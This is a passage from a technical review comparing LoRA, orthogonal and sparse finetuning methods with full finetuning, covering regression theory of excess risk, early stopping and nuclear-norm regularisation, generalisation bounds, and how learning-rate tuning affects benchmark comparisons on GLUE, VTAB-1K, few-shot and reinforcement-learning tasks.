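*LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two methods' excess risk in a linear regression model. It identifies regimes where LoRA has lower risk, both when the data outnumber the unknowns (the overdetermined case) and when they don't (the underdetermined case). The theory predicts that LoRA does better when the difference between the pretraining task and the new task is effectively low-rank. In the example above, this means that a few singular values make up nearly all of Δ*. The theory also explains how a very small rank can improve test accuracy in some settings despite limiting what the model can express.

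The regression example illustrates the underdetermined case. With only 256 examples and 512 unknown weights per output, infinitely many updates fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent from W0 finds the smallest of them. For Gaussian inputs, this update misses half of ‖Δ*‖² on average and adds noise of about 514, so it beats an update of zero only if ‖Δ*‖² is above roughly 1,030. Limiting the rank removes much of the noise but can't recover the missing half, because that part of Δ* acts on input directions that none of the examples contain.

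In *Look Within or Beyond?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues derive bounds on how much the restricted form of PEFT updates limits expressivity. These limits appear as the omitted singular values in the regression formula. A large omitted term is a good reason to prefer full finetuning, but the comparison also has to include the noise term.

Intrinsic dimension is one reason to expect the required change to be simple. It is the smallest number of directions in weight space that training needs to do nearly as well as full finetuning. Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, argued that this number can be small for pretrained language models. But low intrinsic dimension is different from low rank. A random direction in the space of 512 by 512 matrices is, with probability one, a matrix of rank 512, so training can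 succeed along a few random directions while making full-rank updates. The finding also shows only that a small set of updates contains a good one, which full finetuning can reach too.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, gives a different intuition for LoRA, that the change needed to specialise a model must lie in a low-dimensional subspace because finetuning data are limited. The regression example shows that this does not follow, because a small dataset limits how much of Δ* anyone can estimate, but Δ* does not depend on the sample size n. Scarce data are a reason to estimate a simple change even when the true one is complicated.

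In Terry Ma's small tests on real data, restricted updates sometimes had lower error than free training and sometimes higher. One test finetuned part of DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news articles by topic. With 16 examples per topic, rank-one LoRA reached 49.1 per cent accuracy, against 39.1 per cent for free training of the same attention matrices. With 256 examples per topic, free training reached 88.6 per cent and the best LoRA run 85.6 per cent. The theory predicts this reversal. But with 16 examples, rank-four LoRA scored 35.4 per cent, below both rank one and free training, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences at that sample size.

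In the other test, Ma pretrained a small network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, froze its first layer and retrained the output layer on 5 to 9. Even with ten examples per digit, unrestricted training did best, with 80.7 per cent accuracy against 74.4 for rank five and 49.3 for rank two. LoRA could offer little benefit here because the output layer has 256 inputs and ten outputs, so a limit of rank five only cuts the free dimensions from 2,560 to 1,305. Recognising five new digits probably also requires a change of fairly high rank relative to the ten outputs.

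*High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) also models the pretraining stage. Its model is a single attention layer that learns from a large dataset and then receives a rank-one LoRA update from a small one. The data come from a target of the same form, so the required change is exactly rank one. For a layer with D inputs, the number of examples is proportional to D² in pretraining and to D in finetuning. The paper derives exact formulas for the test error as D becomes large, and simulations closely match them.

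The main result concerns errors left over from pretraining. In the version of the model without a softmax, these errors affect finetuning exactly as extra noise would. The variance of this effective noise is

half the original noise variance + squared distance between the true and pretrained attention matrices,

with the distance scaled by the size of the layer. In the cases that Duranthon and colleagues examined, better pretraining always reduced either the test error or the number of finetuning examples needed to reach it. This adds something to the regression example. The part of a task that a low-rank update can't correct remains as error, and it also makes the correctable part harder to learn.

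Duranthon and colleagues found that LoRA, after suitable pretraining, did better than either skipping finetuning or skipping pretraining. They did not compare it with full finetuning. An unrestricted change has on the order of D² unknowns, while the finetuning data grow only in proportion to D, so an unregularised full update would presumably do badly. Whether a well-regularised one would also do badly can't be determined from this model.

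### Sparse updates and rotations

The regression formula extends to other restricted sets. If a method's updates have k independent dimensions, then roughly

excess risk ≈ k/n + squared distance from Δ* to the nearest update in the set.

For curved sets, such as rotations and low-rank matrices, this holds only near the true change and with plenty of data. For the 512 by 512 example with 10,000 examples, it gives these noise costs:

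| Method | Free dimensions k | Noise cost k/n |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 262,144 | 26.2 |
| OFT, dense rotation | 130,816 | 13.1 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 8,128 | 0.81 |
| Block OFT, b = 16 | 3,840 | 0.38 |
| BOFT(9, 2) | 2,304 | 0.23 |
| Sparse, diagonal entries only | 512 | 0.05 |

The distance term can be much larger than the estimation error. If the task adds 0.5 to every diagonal entry of W0, then ‖Δ*‖² = 128. The diagonal method learns this change with an excess risk of about 0.05, while rank-8 LoRA leaves out 126 of the 128. If Δ* is instead a rank-one matrix with the same squared norm and entries of equal magnitude, rank-one LoRA learns it with an excess risk of about 0.1, while the diagonal method leaves out nearly all of it. A structural prior helps when it resembles the change the task requires, and having few parameters doesn't make up for a poor match.

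The estimation error of k/n for a sparse update also assumes that the entries are chosen in advance. A method that picks them using the training data can pick entries that look important only because of noise, which raises the error.

*S²FT* (2024), a paper on structured sparse updates, divides LoRA's excess risk into bias and variance in a similar way. One term in its bound on the bias is the pretrained model's excess risk multiplied by the share of the required rank that LoRA can't cover and by a factor that depends on the required change. If the task needs rank 32 and LoRA has rank 8, the uncovered share is three quarters. Another term is the excess risk that would remain after full finetuning of the layer on unlimited data. Because full finetuning has no error from noise when data is unlimited, the bound limits how badly LoRA can do but doesn't determine which method is better on a finite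 dataset.

### Wrong labels

Noisier data should favour restricted updates, because every estimation error in the table is proportional to the noise variance. In the regression example, quadrupling the noise variance raises the break-even point between rank-8 LoRA and full finetuning from about 25 to about 100.

*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) analyses classification with wrong labels. It first shows that memorisation is limited. Once the training examples outnumber the r(d + k − r) free dimensions of a rank-r LoRA update to a d by k matrix, LoRA can't fit some assignments of labels exactly. LoRA may still be able to fit the wrong labels in a particular dataset exactly.

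Steele also derived how the best rank should depend on noise. Up to constants, the error is

r^(−2α) + (1 + p)rd/n,

where p is the share of wrong labels and α describes how quickly the error from limiting the rank falls as r increases. Minimising this gives a best rank proportional to (n / (d(1 + p)))^(1/(2α + 1)). The predicted effect of wrong labels is small. With α = 1, raising their share from zero to 40 per cent lowers the best rank by only about a tenth.

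Steele's experiments support the limit on memorisation. They trained LoRA on news classification for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). With correct labels, every rank from 2 to 64 fitted over 99 per cent of the training set. With many wrong labels, ranks 2 and 4 could not fit them all, while ranks 32 and 64 came close even when 40 per cent were wrong. Steele then used disagreements between a low-rank and a high-rank adapter to find mislabelled articles. When 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, this method found about 91 per cent of them, but the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way (91.46 against 91.53 per cent).

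None of these experiments included full finetuning, but part of the theory also applies to it. Steele showed, using a linear approximation, that training learns the correct labels first and memorises wrong ones later, because correctly labelled examples share patterns, so their gradients add up, while those from random mistakes mostly don't. This argument doesn't require a low rank, so stopping early should protect full finetuning too, much as it protected high-rank LoRA in the DeiT-Tiny experiments.

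### Soft regularisation as an alternative

The comparison so far has been with full finetuning that fits the training data as closely as possible. The main objection to crediting the restricted set with the lower error is that soft regularisation can also prevent finetuning from fitting noise, without excluding any update.

The effect of early stopping is easy to derive if the training loss is quadratic, as it is in linear regression and approximately is near many solutions. Take one direction in weight space. Let w be the distance moved from the pretrained weights, a the distance at which the training loss is lowest, and λ the curvature, so that the loss is

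½λ(w − a)².

A gradient step of size η changes w by −ηλ(w − a), which multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηλ. After t steps from w = 0, training has therefore covered a fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)^t

of the way to a. A penalty of ½μw², which pulls the weights towards W0, has a similar effect. Setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives λ(w − a) + μw = 0, so the solution covers a fraction λ/(λ + μ). The table compares 100 steps of size 0.1 with the corresponding penalty, μ = 1/(ηt) = 0.1:

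| Curvature λ | Fraction covered with early stopping | Fraction covered with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

Both let the model move freely where the data strongly determine the answer and hold it close to W0 elsewhere.

In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) showed that if η is small enough, the weights after each step of gradient descent exactly solve a least-squares problem with a quadratic penalty that is stronger in flatter directions. They also compared early stopping, in the limit of very small steps, with ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared penalty that is equally strong in every direction. At matching settings, the error of early stopping in estimating the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

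In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) extended this to excess risk on new data. For a broad class of regression problems, the excess risk of gradient descent with a suitable stopping time is at most a constant times that of ridge regression. On some problems, gradient descent's excess risk falls much faster than ridge regression's as the sample grows, even with the best possible ridge penalty.

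Early stopping can reduce the noise cost as much as a low rank does. In linear regression, the curvature in a direction is the variance of the inputs along it. Suppose that 12 of the 512 input directions have variance 1 and the other 500 have variance 0.01. At convergence, every direction contributes 1/n to the noise cost of each output. After 100 steps of size 0.1, a direction contributes only the square of the fraction covered, divided by n. The total for one output is then

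(12 × 1 + 500 × 0.095²)/n ≈ 16.5/n,

where it would have been 512/n at convergence. Over all 512 outputs and 10,000 examples, this comes to about 0.85, almost the same as the 0.81 of rank-8 LoRA. All 262,144 weights are still trainable.

In the original example, however, every input direction has variance 1. Early stopping then covers the same fraction of the way in every direction and has no means of separating signal from noise. Suppose that Δ* has eight singular values of 2 and no others, so that ‖Δ*‖² = 32. The approximate excess risks are:

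| Method | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| No finetuning | 32 |
| Full finetuning to convergence | 26 |
| Full finetuning, best stopping time or squared penalty | 14 |
| Full finetuning, nuclear-norm penalty | 2 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.8 |

Stopping full finetuning at the best time, 55 per cent of the way, roughly halves its error but leaves it far above LoRA's. If the same total of 32 were spread evenly over all 512 singular values, rank-8 LoRA would leave out 31.5 of it, while full finetuning with the best stopping time would still have an excess risk of 14.

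The nuclear norm in the fourth row is the sum of the singular values. Penalising it subtracts a fixed amount from each singular value and sets the smallest ones to zero. Subtracting 0.45, the size of the largest noise singular value, removes nearly all the noise without limiting the rank. It also shrinks the eight real singular values, so the result is somewhat worse than LoRA's with exactly the right rank. Soft regularisation can therefore provide most of LoRA's advantage here, but only if it favours low-rank changes.

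LoRA itself often includes this preference. For any given update BA, the minimum of ½(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²) is the update's nuclear norm, so weight decay on the two factors acts as a nuclear-norm penalty. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) describes LoRA as combining such a penalty with a rank limit, and contrasts it with full finetuning under a squared penalty on the distance from W0. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the penalty can produce a low-rank update without a rank limit. If the inputs to a layer are frozen, the penalised problem has an optimal solution of bounded rank, though the bound can be loose for ordinary layers. Where LoRA's rank is at least as high as that of this solution, the rank limit does not exclude it, so the regularisation comes from the penalty.

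A simulation by Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, shows the difference a penalty can make. The task was to estimate a 64 by 64 matrix of rank four from 2,000 noisy measurements. Without a penalty, the excess risk rose from 0.33 when the method allowed rank four to 1.83 when it allowed rank 32. With a nuclear-norm penalty, it was 0.27 at rank four and stayed there at every higher rank. (The unpenalised method was a truncated one-step estimate, so a full least-squares fit might give different numbers.)

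It is uncertain how far this carries over to neural networks. The curvature changes as the weights move, and optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient for each weight, which changes the directions that early stopping leaves unchanged. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics*, the relationship between the learning rates of LoRA and full finetuning still needs a rigorous theory. Until then, learning-rate sweeps are the practical way to find out how much regularity full finetuning can get from its settings.

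### Why bounds that grow with parameter count prove little

Many theoretical results on LoRA bound the generalisation gap, the amount by which test error exceeds training error. In *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a version of LoRA in which one of the two factors is random and frozen. With high probability, the gap is at most about √r/√N for rank r and N training examples, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the network. The bound holds for every data distribution and every training algorithm. They conclude that a higher rank increases expressivity but widens the gap.

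By this reasoning, full finetuning would have the largest bound because it has the most parameters, but a larger upper bound does not imply a larger error. If one method's error is at most 5 and another's is at most 50, the second may still have the lower error.

The upper bound here is also very high. Kratsios and colleagues use a loss between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. Their bound contains the term 24√(qA/N), where q is the number of trainable parameters, A depends on the network, and N is the number of training examples. Rank-8 LoRA with one frozen factor has 32,768 trainable parameters for a single 4096 by 4096 matrix. Even if A were only 1, this term would stay above 1 until N reached almost 19 million.

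The bound also doesn't depend on how training chooses an update, because it has to hold for every update in the set. Full finetuning stopped after one tiny step has the same parameter count as full finetuning run to convergence, but its generalisation gap is close to that of the pretrained model. In the early-stopping example above, 262,144 weights were trainable, but noise added as much error as it would in a model with about 8,500 free dimensions.

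A lower bound that grew with rank would be stronger evidence, since it would show that extra capacity makes some error unavoidable. The lower bound from Kratsios and colleagues concerns only the number of examples and doesn't grow with r. Arunan J states one that does. For a d by d matrix, it gives an error of at least a constant times rd/n for any method that returns an update of rank at most r, even if the true change has a lower rank r*. This can't be correct as stated when r is greater than r*. An update of rank 4 also has rank at most 32, so a method with a limit of 32 can return it. The same paper proves that a penalised method achieves an error of about r*d/n whatever the limit, which contradicts the lower bound.

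Neither the paper's upper bound nor its experiments depend on this claim. Arunan J finetuned two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on 500 examples at eight ranks from 1 to 128. The 168 runs covered three combinations of model and task, with seven random seeds for each rank. Validation loss was lowest at an intermediate rank in all three combinations. For DistilBERT classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the loss was 0.403 at rank 1, 0.385 at rank 8 and 0.519 at rank 128. For RoBERTa on the same task, it fell from 0.440 at rank 1 to 0.271 at rank 32, then rose to 0.642 at rank 128. For DistilBERT recognising paraphrases, the curve was irregular, and the rise at rank 128 could easily be due to chance.

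The U-shape fits the regression formula, but the runs don't show that noise caused it. They all used the same learning rate and no weight decay. RoBERTa's accuracy dropped from 90 to 65 per cent between ranks 32 and 128, which unstable training could explain as easily as overfitting. Since there were no full-finetuning runs, the rise in error at high ranks can't be extrapolated to full finetuning.

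There is no general theoretical reason to expect error to keep rising with the number of parameters. Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, found that when linear models fit noisy training data perfectly, the overfitting can be harmless, moderate or catastrophic, depending partly on how well the target aligns with the strongest directions in the data. The nominal size of an update can also overstate its complexity. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping, in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, reported that LoRA updates often have a stable rank much lower than their configured rank. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so it is low when a few directions dominate. A rank-64 adapter whose update lies mostly along three directions may fit far less noise than its parameter count suggests.

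## Benchmark comparisons of accuracy on new examples of the task

According to the regression theory, restricted methods should have their largest advantage over full finetuning when training examples are scarce. The benchmark tables in the BOFT paper fit this prediction fairly well, but they are weaker evidence if some methods ran at settings that didn't suit them. Later studies that tuned the settings more thoroughly mostly found smaller differences between methods.

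### The results that first supported the trade-off

GLUE is a collection of tasks in which a model classifies or compares sentences. Liu and colleagues finetuned DeBERTaV3-base, a language model with 184 million parameters, on eight of them. Full finetuning averaged 88.25. BOFT averaged 89.89 with 0.75 million trainable parameters. The gap varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Training examples | Full finetuning | BOFT | Difference |
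|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 83.75 | 88.81 | +5.06 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 89.46 | 92.40 | +2.94 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 91.60 | 91.92 | +0.32 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 69.19 | 72.95 | +3.76 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 95.63 | 96.44 | +0.81 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.03 | 94.23 | +0.20 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 92.40 | 92.10 | −0.30 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 89.90 | 90.25 | +0.35 |

RTE, MRPC and CoLA, which all have fewer than 10,000 training examples, account for about nine tenths of BOFT's lead in average score. On QQP, with 364,000 examples, full finetuning scored slightly higher. STS-B is also small but shows almost no gap.

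The small tasks also have small evaluation sets. RTE has 276 evaluation questions, so a lead of five points amounts to 14 questions. Liu and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, which reduces the effect of differences between training runs but not the effect of which questions happen to be in the set. They also tuned the learning rate, the number of epochs and the dropout (randomly switching off parts of the update during training) for each task, and don't mention using separate data to choose them. If they used the same 276 questions, the RTE score is somewhat too high.

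On GLUE, most of the other restricted methods did little better than full finetuning, so restricting the update was not enough by itself to produce a clear gain. LoRA averaged 88.50, and two methods that insert small trainable layers averaged 88.28 and 88.41. BitFit, which trains only the biases, averaged 86.20.

VTAB-1K consists of 19 image classification tasks with small training sets. Liu and colleagues trained on 800 images per task, starting from DINOv2-large, an image model with about 300 million parameters. They also tested linear probing, which freezes the whole pretrained network and trains only a new output layer. The table leaves that layer out of the parameter counts, because every method trains it:

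| Method | Trainable parameters (millions) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0 | 62.7 |
| BitFit | 0.27 | 74.2 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 1.77 | 76.6 |
| BOFT, b = 8 | 1.99 | 77.9 |
| Block OFT, b = 16 | 2.10 | 77.3 |
| GLoRA, a LoRA variant | 4.87 | 74.5 |
| Full finetuning | 304.4 | 74.6 |

The two extremes, linear probing and full finetuning, both did worse than LoRA, OFT and BOFT, as a U-shaped error curve would predict. However, they did badly on different tasks. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of everyday objects and animals, linear probing scored 73.2 per cent and full finetuning 67.6. On a task that requires locating a shape in a synthetic picture, linear probing scored 25.5 per cent and full finetuning 83.6.

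BOFT matched or beat full finetuning on 18 of the 19 tasks, but four tasks accounted for nearly three quarters of its lead in average score. The largest gap was in counting objects in computer-drawn scenes, where BOFT scored 84.5 and full finetuning 67.2. The other methods' scores on this task follow no clear pattern, with BitFit at 84.1, LoRA at 74.7 and GLoRA at 61.8. Such erratic scores could result from poor training runs as easily as from overfitting.

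In another of the paper's experiments, more expressivity helped at every size. Liu and colleagues finetuned the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw faces whose features match given positions, and measured the remaining error. With OFT, the error fell from 8.88 to 6.41 as the number of trainable parameters rose from 2.7 million to 20.9 million. With BOFT, it fell from 8.07 to 5.67 over almost the same range, while with LoRA it fell only from 8.88 to 8.04. The experiment didn't include full finetuning, so it can't show whether the error would have risen again with a still larger set of updates.

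The benefit of flexibility depended on the task. When the generator had to follow a map of which object belongs in each region, the best OFT and BOFT models scored about the same on a measure of overlap (29.44 and 28.83). Liu and colleagues concluded that this task is easier and needs less flexibility.

### How well tuned were the baselines?

Liu and colleagues write that they used the same settings for all baselines, but they probably did not rerun the baselines on GLUE. *AdaLoRA* (2023), which introduced a LoRA variant that gives more rank to the matrices that seem most important, lists scores for full finetuning, LoRA and four other methods. The BOFT paper has the same scores for all six on all eight tasks, to the second decimal place, and averages over new random seeds would not match so exactly.

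Reusing published baselines is common, but here it makes the full-finetuning score depend on how well full finetuning was tuned in *AdaLoRA*. According to that paper's appendix, each method used the best of eight learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.001. Full finetuning usually needs a much lower rate than LoRA, so the lowest rate in this shared range may have been too high for it. The rates listed for AdaLoRA itself go up to 0.0022, which is above the stated range. Liu and colleagues then did new tuning for OFT and BOFT. Each new method therefore received more tuning than the baselines it was compared with.

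The same paper contains results that favour full finetuning. On XSum, a task of summarising news articles in one sentence, full finetuning scored 45.49 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, while LoRA's best score was 43.95. Both LoRA and the new variant improved steadily with more parameters. On CNN/DailyMail, another news dataset, LoRA scored 45.03 and full finetuning scored 44.16.

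For VTAB-1K, Liu and colleagues searched over learning rates for every method and reported the best final accuracy on the test images. They therefore used the same images to choose the learning rate and to measure accuracy. This raises every method's score, especially for methods whose accuracy varies most with the learning rate.

On VTAB-1K, only OFT and BOFT received two additional regularisers. One was weight decay, which shrinks the matrix Q that generates the rotation and so pulls the rotation towards the identity. The other was a form of dropout that randomly replaces parts of the rotation with the identity during training. Both keep the model closer to its pretrained state. Part of BOFT's lead may therefore come from soft regularisation, which full finetuning could also have used as a penalty on distance from W0.

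The paper's experiments on Llama-2-7B had no full-finetuning baseline. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, BOFT scored 50.6, LoRA 50.2 and OFT 50.1, all at one learning rate.

### Retests with a separate learning rate for each method

Small leads at a shared learning rate are weak evidence that one method is better, as Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) showed for LoRA in *Learning Rate Matters*. Of the 64 papers on LoRA variants they examined, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate, and only one had searched over learning rate, batch size (the number of examples per training step) and rank together. Some of the papers claimed large gains, such as an improvement of around 10 per cent on GSM8K for PiSSA.

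Lee and colleagues then compared nine variants with plain LoRA, using up to 16 learning rates. They tested all nine on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and four of them on models of up to 13 billion parameters. The tasks covered mathematics, code, commonsense reasoning and following instructions. When each method used its best learning rate, the differences mostly shrank to one or two per cent. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best and worst of the ten methods were 0.84 points apart on mathematics.

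Their results for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics show how a shared rate can mislead. These are the accuracies at rank 128 with 64 examples per step:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | **20.68** |
| 0.00063 | **20.46** | 19.11 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 |

PiSSA appears to be better by half at the lowest of these rates, while LoRA leads by more than four points at the highest. The two methods differ by 0.22 points at their best rates (in bold), which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

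Lee and colleagues attribute the different best learning rates to the curvature of the loss. As in the early-stopping example, each step multiplies the remaining distance along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Training diverges if η is above 2/λ for any direction, so the largest curvature limits the learning rate. PiSSA starts training at a point where the largest curvature is about ten times that of plain LoRA, and its best learning rate on Qwen3-0.6B was about ten times lower.

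The retest also makes it harder to attribute the rise in error in the U-shaped curve to rank alone. When Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rates, accuracy on Gemma-3-1B tended to rise with rank for all the methods, up to rank 256. Arunan J used one learning rate for all ranks, and error rose sharply at rank 128. Tuning was not the only difference between the studies, since Lee and colleagues trained on about 100,000 examples and Arunan J on 500.

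Lee and colleagues compared constrained methods with one another but not with full finetuning. They left out BOFT because its two structural settings would have made the search much larger. Their results suggest that BOFT's lead of 0.4 points over LoRA on GSM8K means little, but don't show that its lead over full finetuning would disappear. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that some variants they did not test have beaten LoRA in thorough sweeps, in one case by about 2 per cent.

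Poor tuning can hurt the restricted method too. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA and full finetuning on recognising unsafe prompts, with 15 random seeds for each method and learning rates fixed in advance. On an encoder, a model that reads and classifies text, full finetuning was more accurate, and ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full finetuning run. But both learning rates were four times too high. This lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full finetuning's by only 0.2, so the choice of rate may explain much of LoRA's deficit.

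That result is also a reason not to give too much weight to the learning rates in *AdaLoRA*. Its lowest rate was six times the best one for full finetuning in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, but a rate four times too high had done little harm. It is unknown whether the same is true of DeBERTaV3 on a task as small as RTE. Only a new sweep of learning rates could show how much of the five-point gap would remain.

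### Finetuning with a few examples per class

The argument for restriction should be strongest when there are only a handful of examples, but it is also hardest to test fairly then, because no examples are left over for choosing the settings. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrated the problem with ten tasks from one set of satellite images, each with a single training image per class. The best learning rate for the pretrained network differed by a factor of 25 between tasks. On one task, accuracy ranged from about 20 to over 60 per cent depending on the settings.

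Luo and colleagues' benchmark, FewTrans, draws 600 small tasks from each of ten image datasets. A task usually has between 2 and 15 classes and at most ten training images per class. To avoid picking one setting, they find settings that work well on a separate dataset and build a grid around them, with learning rates up to five times higher and lower. They finetune at every point of the grid and average the resulting classifiers' outputs. A method that works only in a narrow range of settings is less accurate after this averaging.

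The first comparison used the image half of CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probing | 77.2 |
| Full finetuning | 81.0 |
| LoRA | 81.2 |
| BitFit | 81.2 |
| Best PEFT method (TSA) | 82.3 |

The confidence intervals are about one point either way, so full finetuning and LoRA score about the same. Full finetuning of both halves of CLIP scored 82.7. Six methods that mainly train a few additional input vectors, called prompts, scored between 80.1 and 81.5. The highest score, 83.8, came from finetuning only the text half, which is also a restriction but a much looser one than learning a prompt.

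For image-only models, Luo and colleagues found that every PEFT method except linear probing had a slightly higher average accuracy than full finetuning. These results don't support their claim that full finetuning consistently outperforms PEFT. LoRA also did better in a paired test over 6,000 tasks, with 77.66 per cent against 76.81 for full finetuning. With so many tasks, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and was not statistically significant on six of the ten datasets.

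Full finetuning did not overfit severely, even though it trained every weight on so few images. To explain this, Luo and colleagues measured the size of the updates. In each block of layers, full finetuning changed the weights by a distance of 0.01 to 0.07, while LoRA changed them by 0.4 to 1.0. Full finetuning thus made the smallest updates, although it could have changed the weights in the most ways. The researchers argue that staying so close to the pretrained weights acts as regularisation, much like early stopping in the regression example. The measurements fit this explanation but don't test it, which would require forcing full finetuning to make larger updates and checking whether accuracy falls.

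Small changes to the weights could still considerably change what the network computes. In the last layers, full finetuning moved the internal representations of images further from the pretrained ones than LoRA did.

The averaging in FewTrans probably also helps full finetuning. In a test on the satellite images, individual settings gave accuracies between 42 and 71 per cent, while the average over learning rates reached 70. A single model trained at a badly chosen setting would therefore be much less accurate than the benchmark scores suggest. The results show that full finetuning can avoid overfitting on a few images at some settings, but not necessarily all.

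### Full finetuning and LoRA with both learning rates swept

Thinking Machines ran the most direct comparison on language models. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and swept the learning rate separately for every condition. The main datasets were Tulu3, which teaches models to follow instructions, and OpenThoughts3, which contains worked reasoning. Thinking Machines measured the loss on text rather than the share of correct answers, because loss varies more smoothly and makes small differences easier to see.

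Full finetuning and high-rank LoRA followed nearly the same curve, with loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank runs followed this curve at first but then fell behind it, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly than with full finetuning. On a model with one billion parameters, high-rank LoRA finished ahead of full finetuning on one dataset and behind on the other, which Thinking Machines thought might be random variation.

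Thinking Machines attributes the slowdown to a lack of capacity. Earlier research found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, and a typical training text has a loss of around one bit per token (a word or part of a word). Rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so it could store roughly 6 million bits, enough to memorise about 6 million tokens. This is only a rough guide, because learning general patterns takes less capacity than memorising every token, and no one has measured how much less.

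These experiments leave little room for overfitting, because the main runs passed through the data only once and a model could not lower its loss by memorising examples it would see again. The GLUE runs, by contrast, made up to 34 passes over the RTE training set for OFT. Parity after a single pass is therefore good evidence that full finetuning doesn't, as a rule, generalise worse, but it is weaker evidence about repeated training on a few thousand examples.

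The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full finetuning across models. A fit to sweeps of 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8, and the best rates for the encoder in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* differed by a factor of exactly ten. For runs of up to about 100 steps, the factor seemed nearer 15. LoRA learns slowly at first because its B matrix starts at zero, so short runs need a higher rate. Thinking Machines has no satisfactory explanation for the factor of ten itself.

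Rank, by contrast, had little influence on the best learning rate, which changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. This is because LoRA divides BA by r. BA is a sum of r rank-one terms, each with the same expected change at the first step, so dividing by r gives an average whose expected change doesn't depend on r.

Large batches hurt LoRA more than full finetuning. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap between the two methods grew with the batch size, and raising the rank did not close it. A gap caused by limited expressivity would have shrunk as the rank rose, so the likely cause is that LoRA writes its update as a product of two matrices. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the penalty may matter little in practice. But a benchmark that uses the same large batch size for all methods puts LoRA at a disadvantage unrelated to its expressivity.

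LoRA's performance also depends on which weight matrices it is applied to. Hu and colleagues had applied it only to the attention matrices, which control how a model combines information from different words. Thinking Machines found that this learned more slowly than applying it to the other large matrices, known as MLP layers, even with the same number of trainable parameters. *AdaLoRA* had reported a similar result on GLUE. With 0.3 million trainable parameters, LoRA scored 85.56 on RTE when applied to all the weight matrices and 83.75 when applied to two attention matrices. Full finetuning also scored 83.75, so LoRA's advantage on this task depended on which matrices it was applied to.

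### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full finetuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems with a policy gradient method, which makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that problem. They chose Llama because the pretraining data for Qwen models already included material that improves their mathematics. At their best learning rates, the two methods reached the same peak accuracy, within the noise of the results. LoRA also performed well over a wider range of learning rates. Experiments with Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems gave similar results.

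Thinking Machines had predicted this by estimating how much information the training provides. For each answer, the update is the product of two things: a direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely, and a number saying how much better than average the answer was. Only the number depends on what counts as correct. If the reward is simply right or wrong, an answer supplies about one bit. The run on one of the datasets used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it supplied at most

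10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits.

Rank-1 LoRA has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times this number. In supervised finetuning, by contrast, every token of a worked solution carries information, so the amount to learn grows with the solution's length.

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result in *Tina*, using LoRA and reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their best version solved 43.33 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME competition and cost nine dollars to train and test. The Tina models were competitive with other reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning from the same base, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a single problem changes the score by more than three points.

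*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trainable parameters much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, keeps the two strongest singular directions of each pretrained matrix fixed and changes how they combine, using a weighted sum of a few fixed random matrices. Only the weights in this sum are trained. Many layers can share the same weights, so the whole update can consist of a single trainable number.

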